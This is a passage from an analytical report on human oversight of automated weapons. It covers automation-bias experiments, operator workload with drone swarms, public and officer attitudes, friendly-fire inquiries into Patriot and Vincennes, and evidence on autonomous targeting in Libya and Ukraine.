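A treaty that required a person to approve each attack would protect civilians only if that person sometimes refused for good reasons. American diplomats in Geneva questioned whether this would happen, using the example of an operator who presses the button by reflex. Researchers can test for this behaviour by giving people a wrong recommendation and counting how many accept it. Accepting it without enough checking is called automation bias. Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when the evidence favours it.

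Researchers cannot run these experiments on real attacks, so participants have worked with paper tables, pictures of aircraft and simulated drones. The results therefore show how people behave in simplified tasks where nobody dies.

### Redirecting missiles

In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a Tomahawk cruise missile that a controller could redirect in flight. The Navy expected a single strike to involve up to 128 missiles, some of which might circle until a new target appeared. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain examined how far software should help the controller choose which missile to send.

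The 64 participants were students at the University of Virginia who had trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each made two decisions on paper, using a table that showed which missiles could reach a new target and how much time remained. For one of the decisions, the table also ranked the missiles with shaded circles, from black for the best fit to white for a poor one. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the software's formula could not take into account intelligence they had received. Noticing such omissions is a main reason for keeping a person in the loop.

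The ranking made the students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Those with a wrong ranking made significantly more mistakes than those with a correct one (p = 0.024). They took no longer to decide, although they had a reason to doubt the ranking. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the next prototype should list the missiles that could do the job but recommend none.

Two decisions on paper are weak evidence about trained controllers. The students with the wrong ranking also had to weigh conflicting information, so their problem may have been harder in itself. And the students were choosing a missile for a target somebody else had assigned, not deciding whether to attack. But Cummings and Guerlain cite a similar result from Sarter and Schroeder, who studied pilots dealing with ice in flight. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better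 and those with wrong advice did worse.

Giving operators a veto may not help much either. In a later simulation, each operator managed the schedules of several drones. Those who were "on the loop", meaning that the software went ahead unless they objected, showed signs of automation bias.

### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested whether knowing something about AI protects people from automation bias. Their participants were 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, judging by features such as the shape of the tail. Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and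 they had 10 or 7 seconds for each answer.

In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the recommendation was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people changed their answer after an algorithm's recommendation. Using a statistical model, they estimated the probability of a change at 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the higher rate in the middle group to beginners' overconfidence. In their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot can tell when to doubt it.

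However, these percentages include people who corrected a wrong answer on good advice. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, so many of them could hardly identify the aircraft. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm that has reportedly been tested extensively. The drop at the upper end is also uncertain, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

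Participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence for the explanation. When those with little background in AI switched between a right and a wrong answer, only about half of the switches were from wrong to right, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with cadets because members of the public do not authorize air strikes. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure mistakes rather than changes of mind, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide, and separated cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong.

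The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they believed the source had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources. At least in this task, most cadets did not accept recommendations automatically.

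Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is hard to interpret because the trials counted seem to include ones in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The percentages for cadets rest on 516 trials, close to the total number of trials with an algorithm, which should be about 524 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and an algorithm in four of the nine conditions).

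The comparison also cannot show that military training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered for both the survey and an army career, and they got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. The civilians had also answered three years earlier, before many people had used an AI chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because recognising a tail shape requires no knowledge of technology. The task does not require any, but people's willingness to believe an algorithm may well have changed in those three years.

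Both aircraft experiments may understate automation bias, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an officer who approves targets from a list sees the software's answer first. Real systems may also be right so often that people stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The Patriot crews who trusted their air defence system before it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 may have been affected in a similar way.

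Having software explain its recommendations does not reliably help. According to other research that Kahn and colleagues cite, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Making people verify the answer themselves works better. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and warns that interfaces also contribute to automation bias, even among highly trained pilots.

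An army could apply these findings by hiding the software's classification until the operator has recorded his own. But an operator with many vehicles may not have time for this.

### How more vehicles leave less time

If each drone in a group requests permission to attack once every ten minutes, an operator with N drones receives 6N requests an hour and has 600 ÷ N seconds for each. The last column assumes that the operator spends a third of the time on other work, such as routes and radio messages.

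| Drones | Requests per hour | Seconds per request | Seconds left after other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 600 | 400 |
| 2 | 12 | 300 | 200 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 180 | 20 | 13 |
| 100 | 600 | 6 | 4 |

In the invented attack, the remote crew took five minutes from finding the carrier to firing, mostly because they waited for a lorry to turn off. An operator who spent that long on every request could handle two drones and do nothing else. With thirty drones, he would have 20 seconds for each request, about as long as some Israeli officers reportedly took to approve each target in Gaza.

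These averages are optimistic, because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. Suppose ten drones send requests at random times, and the operator takes 50 seconds over each and is busy five sixths of the time. A standard formula for queues gives the average wait before he looks at a request as 50 × 5/6 ÷ (2 × 1/6), or 125 seconds. A carrier driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers about two kilometres in that time and may have reached the village.

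Hurried checks can still prevent wrong attacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 objects, the software at the low threshold selected 18 lawful targets and about 20 other objects. An operator who approved all the lawful targets and let through 8% of the others, roughly the rate at which the cadets accepted wrong advice, would reduce the wrong attacks to fewer than two. But this assumes that the operator and the software make different mistakes. If the software mistakes a tractor for a carrier, the operator may too, particularly if he has six seconds and the same blurred picture.

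Time pressure may also make people rely more on the software. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested this hypothesis in a missile-planning experiment, described in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Horowitz and Kahn's results loosely fit it, since people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after an algorithm's advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds had a shorter time limit, but they also hid more features and always came last, so the time limit may not have been the cause.

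According to the research summarised in *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the number of robots one person can handle depends on the ratio of how long each can work unattended to how long the operator needs to service it. If a drone can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, ten drones take up all of the operator's time. An army that wants more drones per operator can raise the confidence threshold so that the software sends fewer requests, but it will then miss more targets. It can also let one decision cover many vehicles.

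Julie Adams of Oregon State University tested that last option in the field. IEEE Spectrum reports that earlier research with ground robots had suggested one person could not manage very many, because workload rose with their number and performance often fell. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, 2023) examines people who commanded mixed swarms of air and ground vehicles in mock towns at American military training sites. The exercises were part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the final exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. Adams's team estimated the commanders' workload with an algorithm, and the commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

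The commanders completed their missions, although their estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said these periods lasted only a few minutes at a time. That may not matter when the vehicles are looking around a building, but if a hundred drones each requested permission to attack at the rate in the table, thirty requests would arrive during three minutes of overload.

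They managed so many vehicles because they did not steer them individually. Adams told Oregon State University that a commander selects a "play" and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. Her results are good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but they do not show that the person could judge each object it might attack. If a play included attacks, the commander would be approving a kind of action in an area, much like the commander who sent the searching drone after carriers.

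An operator who does not check every object might still notice when something goes wrong. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes a test of this ability, in which participants watch a seven-second clip of a moving swarm and report the colour of a drone that vanishes partway through. The paper treats performance as depending partly on the size of the previous swarm, so an operator's capacity may not be a fixed number of vehicles. Noticing a missing drone is much easier to score than noticing a wrong target, but it is much further from the judgement the law requires.

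### Whom people blame

The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment without weapons. Participants had two minutes to find objects in a room and could earn $20 by finding seven. All of them succeeded, but a humanoid robot called Robovie told them they had found only five. In interviews afterwards, 65% said Robovie was at least partly to blame for the wrong score. A researcher in another room was controlling the robot, so most participants blamed a remotely piloted machine for something a person had done.

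How a machine is described can affect how much people blame it. In three experiments, psychologists gave people written accounts of accidents in which machines had caused harm, and people blamed the machines more if the account called them "autonomous robots" rather than "machines". In the military case, an armed humanoid robot killed a teenage girl during a raid, and people blamed it more if the account made it sound more sophisticated. They did not blame the humans responsible for its safe operation any less. A manufacturer that advertises a weapon as "fully autonomous" might therefore direct some public anger at the machine, but nothing in these experiments suggests that people would be less angry at the operators.

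Other researchers gave participants in the United States, Japan and Germany an example from Sparrow, in which an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. These participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they did partly excuse the people who worked with it. The two results may be compatible. Sparrow's weapon acts for its own reasons, so readers can easily think of it as a disobedient soldier, while a robot whose guns go off in a raid may still seem like poorly maintained equipment.

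In a Dutch survey, defence ministry staff trusted and supported human-operated drones more than autonomous weapons, but they also assigned more blame for what the human-operated drones did. Perhaps they found it easier to blame an action when they could imagine a person behind it. If so, an army could attract less criticism by using autonomous weapons, even though its own staff trust them less.

These experiments mostly compare a machine with the people who use it, and provide little evidence of how the public would divide blame among an operator, a commander, a programmer and a manufacturer. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham also note that earlier research examined only a single agent or a machine under human supervision. Their three studies, with 628 participants in all, looked at harm to which a person and a machine both contribute while acting independently. An example might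 be a pilot and an uncrewed wingman who each fire at the same convoy.

Even knowing exactly whom the public blames would not show who ought to be responsible. Participants in the Robovie study were mistaken about who had scored them, and they would presumably have answered differently if they had known about the researcher. Similarly, someone who reads a short story about a drone strike doesn't know the drone's confidence threshold, its test results or what the engineers told the commander, and responsibility under the tracing condition depends on such facts. The experiments do count against the prediction that the public will find nobody to blame when an autonomous weapon errs. People seem ready to blame a machine, a person or both, though they may blame the wrong one.

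### Whether officers and the public accept the weapons

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. The officers read descriptions of an AI system in a large war against a comparable power. Nine features varied at random, including the system's purpose, its autonomy, its contribution to the mission and the number of civilians killed. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

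Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. The neutral midpoint was 0.5, so the average officer leaned slightly towards trusting even the fully autonomous systems. Officers were particularly wary of combining full autonomy with strikes, and one wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, had given a gloomier summary, that service members question the merits of teaming with AI in such a war. That summary is also consistent with an average just above neutral.

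Harm to civilians affected the officers' answers much more than military need did. Trust was 0.31 lower with the highest number of civilian deaths than with two at most, and 0.05 higher with a high contribution to the mission than with a medium one. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation.

Randomly mixing the features lets Lushenko separate these effects, but it also produces odd cases, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. The survey covered systems for strategic decisions, and officers might answer differently about a drone over a village. It also measured stated trust rather than behaviour, and an officer who reports distrust may still approve the software's targets during an operation.

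Public opposition to autonomous weapons looks firmer in simple polls than in experiments. In an Ipsos poll for the campaign Stop Killer Robots around the end of 2020, 61% of respondents across 28 countries opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and 21% supported it. Respondents were told that these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, but were given no military reason for using them. In survey experiments that Horowitz reported in 2016, Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries or armed groups were doing so.

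Another experiment presented 999 Americans with a commander's choice between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone during a UN-authorised operation against insurgents. Their preference depended significantly on which drone they thought was more likely to hit the wrong target. A poll about "killer robots" in general doesn't specify an error rate, so respondents have to assume one, possibly based on films.

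Campaigners cite public opposition partly because Additional Protocol I refers to "the dictates of public conscience". That argument is weaker if opposition depends on whether the question mentions friendly troops, since either side can then commission a poll that suits it. A widely held opinion can also conflict with the law. One of the officers in Lushenko's survey would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. The rule of proportionality sets no such ratio, and a commander who relied on one could launch an unlawful attack that most of the public supported.

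## Accident investigations of automated air defences

Official accident inquiries deal with real targets, unlike laboratory experiments on automation bias, which use made-up ones. Investigators can sometimes compare a weapon's recordings with what its crew remembered. The best-documented cases concern air defences whose crews were at the controls when the accidents happened.

Three accidents within eleven days during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involved the Patriot, an American system of radars, computers and missile launchers made by Raytheon. Patriot units were there to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, they had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

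### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery shot it down. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which allow a reconstruction step by step:

1. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, so they were very broad. When the Tornado began its descent, its flight path met them.
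2. The identification signal should have prevented the error. In an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system, a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. The battery's encrypted mode was working, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.
3. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
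4. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on Iraq's own weapons or on spotting false alarms.
5. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men aboard. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

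Designers contributed to the accident through the broad criteria and, on the British side, a cockpit that might not show an IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence does not specify whether Raytheon's engineers or army staff chose the criteria. Commanders contributed by setting the rules of engagement, deciding to operate a battery with poor communications, and planning return routes without accounting for the Patriots' positions. The operators contributed by deciding quickly, as the army had trained them to do. The board also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor, but it meant that the crew were working largely cut off from headquarters, and a person still launched the missile.

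The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". American investigators concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. The British board put more weight on the Patriot, but also criticised the Tornado's IFF and the instructions given to British aircrew.

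### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reported that the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one. Another Patriot crew had thought they were facing the same kind of weapon the day before. The Air Force said the pilot did not know that the radar was American, although Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes another F-16 pilot who complained that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis".

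The F-16's pilot made the final decision, but his instruments showed him a signal without the nationality of its operators. Commanders had not kept the two forces reliably informed about each other. Public accounts do not establish whether the software or the Patriot crew caused the lock-on. The Defense Science Board concluded only that the pilot had believed the battery was hostile, and that the data on all three accidents were often too limited to identify exact causes.

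On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that his last e-mail home listed avoiding Patriots among his main concerns. Two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and a command centre ordered the battery that seemed to be the target to prepare to launch. A second report adds little confirmation if both batteries use the same software and make the same mistake.

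*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported, more than 20 months after White's death, that US Central Command had traced the shooting to operators at the two batteries. Central Command also found violations of procedure at the command level, but its published summary did not explain why the batteries had misidentified the aircraft, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. A reporter who had accompanied a Patriot unit for CBS-11 News (2004) found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. If they did, designers share the blame with the operators and the command centre. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the "young men" responsible.

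### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas defended by Patriots. Patriot crews engaged all nine, and each engagement certainly or probably succeeded. During the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each of 60 Patriot units had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. One fatal error per million chances would produce two or three attacks on friendly aircraft. Most units saw far fewer flights, so the actual error rate must have been higher, but it could still have looked excellent in a test.

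Of these eleven engagements, nine were correct and two (18%) hit the coalition's own aircraft. As in the earlier example of the drone sent to an area with few targets, a small error rate was dangerous because real targets were rare. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which a largely automatic procedure and a crew that trusts the system make sense, but commanders used it where there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

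The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft and repairs to the encrypted IFF mode, which had already performed poorly in exercises. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote in 2005 that evaluators needed to test the system with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of that office, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that crews who cannot distinguish a missile from an aircraft need much more restrictive rules of engagement.

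### Operating modes on warships

More operator control can mean several things, as naval air defences show. Aegis, which the US Navy uses on its cruisers and destroyers, combines radar, computers and missiles. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes four modes:

- In manual mode, a person must start each engagement.
- In semi-automatic mode, software handles part of the preparation, and a person decides whether to fire.
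- In "Auto SM", software does more of the work, but a person must still act before a missile leaves the ship.
- In "Auto-Special", the ship fires at anything that meets conditions the crew entered beforehand, unless a person stops it.

Officers aboard write the conditions for automatic firing, so they do part of the work that this discussion has assigned to designers.

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles and may have only seconds to fire. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and shoots at objects whose speed and course fit its settings, without an identification friend or foe (IFF) check. In manual mode, a person must give the command to fire, and a "hold fire" control blocks automatic shooting. Keeping the gun from firing is also risky. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark while its Phalanx was on standby, killing 37 sailors.

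### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, drew on the ship's data tapes. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily in its assigned corridor and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a descending F-14 fighter.

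The error began with the identification code. Just after the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected it on his console and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the aircraft moved away, the area from which his equipment accepted IFF replies stayed near the airport at Bandar Abbas, which the Iranian military also used. Weather conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far. He probably received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and he reported the airliner as an F-14.

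The petty officer who reported on air contacts then called out falling altitudes, at times shouting, though his console would have shown them rising. He may have confused altitude with distance. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously changes the evidence to fit what he expects. The ship's senior air-defence officer passed the reports to the captain, Will Rogers, without checking his own screen. Several men later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet at launch, but the tapes show nearly 13,000. At least one of them was remembering the airliner's altitude as it fell after the missiles hit.

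The crew fired those missiles manually. Rogers turned a key, and another crew member pressed a button to authorise the launch. One Phalanx gun was broken, and the other was set to automatic with "hold fire" on.

Operators made most of the direct errors, but designers had made those errors easier to make. The commander, Rogers, used large screens that could not show altitude, and an operator had to move the IFF reception area by hand. Rogers had reorganised the watch so that his senior air-defence officer also handled radio reports, while an inexperienced officer filled another air-defence post. Superiors ashore and afloat had supplied little information about airline traffic, and the admiral who approved the engagement had no data link to check the identification.

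Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Even so, he found no negligence or culpable conduct and thought Rogers had acted prudently on the information he received. General George Crist, the regional commander, censured the air-defence officer for not verifying his reports. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended withdrawing the censure, and the defence secretary agreed. Crowe considered Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. The inquiry had no access to the airliner's flight recorder, and the American military was judging its own officers.

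### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest operator can similarly protect an automated system's reputation by absorbing the blame for its failure, even if he had little control over it. Her cases are civilian and include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off cooling pumps and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for an important water level, and managers had tolerated clogged filters for weeks.

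Elish also describes how American regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot is left to blame when the handover goes wrong. An army could likewise treat the Patriot crew's minute as proof that they had a chance to decide.

The F/A-18 case fits Elish's argument best, because investigators named operators without publicly explaining the misidentification. The Tornado case fits it badly, because American investigators cleared the crew and the British board identified faults that others had built in earlier. Elish accepts that crumple zones do not form after every accident. In the Vincennes case, officials praised the equipment and attributed much of the error to human stress, as she would expect, but they also protected the crew in the end.

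One can argue against Elish that these operators really could refuse to fire. Rogers had planned to fire when the airliner was 20 miles away but held off until it was about 10. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who was in a Patriot post when a Raytheon representative ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Even the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have waited, which would probably have saved the aircraft.

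But a person also needs a reason to refuse to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a hostile symbol, no IFF reply and no contrary evidence on their screens. If the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them. Aboard the Vincennes, several consoles showed the correct altitude, and an officer had stood up and told Rogers that the contact might be an airliner. The crew of the nearby frigate Sides saw the aircraft climbing, and their captain judged it harmless, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. The argument that a person could have refused therefore counts more heavily against the Vincennes crew, who could have found the contrary evidence in time.

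Giving operators more control also has limits. It might have saved the Tornado if the Patriot crew had also received a wider picture of the airspace. On the Vincennes, people already controlled the launch, and they introduced errors that were not in the data.

### How far the accidents generalise

An error rate for automated weapons, or even for air defences alone, can't be calculated from four accidents. Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so they leave out the crews who correctly ignored a false alarm. Secrecy also limits the evidence. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and the public version of the Vincennes investigation omits the rules of engagement and the section on the ship's combat doctrine.

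All these crews were also defending themselves or others against what looked like an imminent attack. The drone in the invented attack could leave a doubtful vehicle alone without endangering its operator, so its designers and commander would have less excuse for a hasty strike. But a village road holds more kinds of civilian object than an air corridor, and the operator could not stop the drone.

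The software was old and followed rules that people could read, so the British board could examine the Patriot's criteria and judge them too broad. Investigators could not read a neural network's criteria in the same way. Newer equipment has not ended such accidents. In December 2024 the American cruiser Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes that accident, and a near miss with another aircraft, to many problems, some systemic.

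## Battlefield evidence from Libya and Ukraine

The officers who investigated the Vincennes had the ship's data tapes and could question the crew. Anyone who asks whether a drone on a battlefield chose its own target usually has only wreckage, video clips and statements from one of the warring sides. This evidence often shows what the drone hit, but rarely whether a person or the software selected the target.

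### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In the spring of 2020, the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli drove back the troops of General Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

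The Panel's wording doesn't support the interpretation, common among news outlets, that a robot had killed people on its own for the first time. Because of the word "or", the sentence would still be true if remotely piloted drones had made all the strikes. The remark about programming describes how the weapons were set up, and the Panel gives no date, place or victim for any attack made that way. It attributes heavy losses among Haftar's air defences to the drones and the autonomous weapons together. As WRVO (2021) noted, the Panel never says explicitly that an autonomous weapon killed anyone.

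The Panel was looking for breaches of the embargo, so it had to show only that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya. It listed the weapon as an illegal transfer by Turkey, identified on 27 May 2020. The same list includes a Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives on radars. Neither entry describes a strike. Some of the Panel's sources on the campaign are confidential military ones, so outsiders cannot check where the claim about programming came from.

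Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher quoted in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), said the Kargu-2 was known to be capable of attacking people autonomously, but that it was not known whether it had done so and that verification would be difficult. The evidence for that capability comes partly from STM's own claims. The article nevertheless states that, according to the United Nations, the drone contributed to casualties, which the Panel did not write.

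UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* suggests that the drones could probably pick out moving objects in video but could not set priorities or apply the law of war, and that operators who programmed them still exercised "a form of human control". This standard for autonomy is much stricter than the one in this report, which even crude software can meet.

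### What each kind of evidence can establish

To show that software chose a target, an investigator has to establish that the drone was able to choose targets, that nobody was steering it at the time, and that nobody had picked out the object beforehand. Most published evidence addresses only one of these points.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage with a camera and a computer | The drone could run image recognition | Whether the software navigated, held a target lock or searched for targets |
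| No antenna or modem | Nobody could steer that drone by radio | Whether a pilot used a fibre-optic cable; whether a person chose the target before launch; how other drones of the model work |
| No radio signal during the flight | The drone was probably not sending pictures to a pilot | Whether it could receive commands; whether the listeners missed a signal |
| Recovered software | Which classes of object the software could recognise, and perhaps the planned route | Which functions the crew had switched on |
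| Video | What the drone attacked and how it moved | Who was steering; what the clips left out |
| Official statement | What a government wants others to believe, sometimes with details only it could know | Whether it is true, unless others can examine the material |
| Maker's claim | Which functions the company advertises | Whether they work, and whether anyone used them in a given attack |

Official statements need particular care when the speaker has something to gain. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that a Ukrainian major general called a new Russian drone, the MS001, a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. He listed its parts in support and, in the same statement, complained about slow procurement of Ukraine's own drones. The parts may well be in the wreckage, but their presence would establish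 only the point in the first row of the table.

### How jamming led to target lock

Most pilots of small attack drones in Ukraine steer by video sent over radio. Jammers drown out the signal, and trees and buildings block it as the drone descends, so a pilot can lose the picture in the last seconds before impact. Target-lock software can then finish the attack on an object the pilot has already marked. Some crews replace the radio link with a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam, but the cable adds weight and limits range.

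The Molniya, a cheap Russian attack aircraft made largely of foam and plywood, shows how common target lock has become. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, states that every mass-produced version now has this function, which follows a target by contrast and movement. CSIS gives about 2,200 reported launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the Lancet, a far more expensive Russian loitering munition. These figures do not measure how many attacks relied on target lock, but they suggest that it is the most widespread form of machine targeting in the war.

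Some of the evidence for target lock is fairly good. Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", identified the function on the Molniya from intercepted footage. Intercepted video is more useful than published video because the attacker didn't select it for an audience.

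Published video can still reveal failures. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a clip from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The clip shows that the lock can fail, but not how often. Video can also weaken a manufacturer's case. The Lancet's manufacturer said it had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and its upgraded guidance suggested that software had steered the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who spoke to CSIS thought the flight path in the footage looked more like that of a human-piloted drone.

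Success rates for target lock are hard to use unless their publishers explain what they counted. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, jamming or faults stop 40 before the pilot can lock on, and 48 of the other 60 hit the marked object. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a success rate of 80%, while the unit's commander would record 48%. Neither number would measure how many of the marked objects were lawful targets.

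The vocabulary is also ambiguous. Charter 97's *NYT*, a summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes Ukrainian drones that can target and attack independently "at the final stage". This could describe either drones that search for targets or a target lock. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* finds that Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy and that its armed forces use "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". A Ukrainian officer who calls a drone autonomous may therefore mean only that it has no crew.

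### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia in wooden cabins on lorries. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the SBU used 117 drones and as many pilots, who controlled them through Russian mobile networks. The SBU claimed hits on 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of them.

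The SBU later said that when some drones lost their signal, software flew them along a planned route to a designated target, where the warhead detonated automatically. This account suggests target lock or an aim point set in advance. The SBU's video, filmed by the drones' cameras, shows several bombers burning but not which drones had lost their signal by then.

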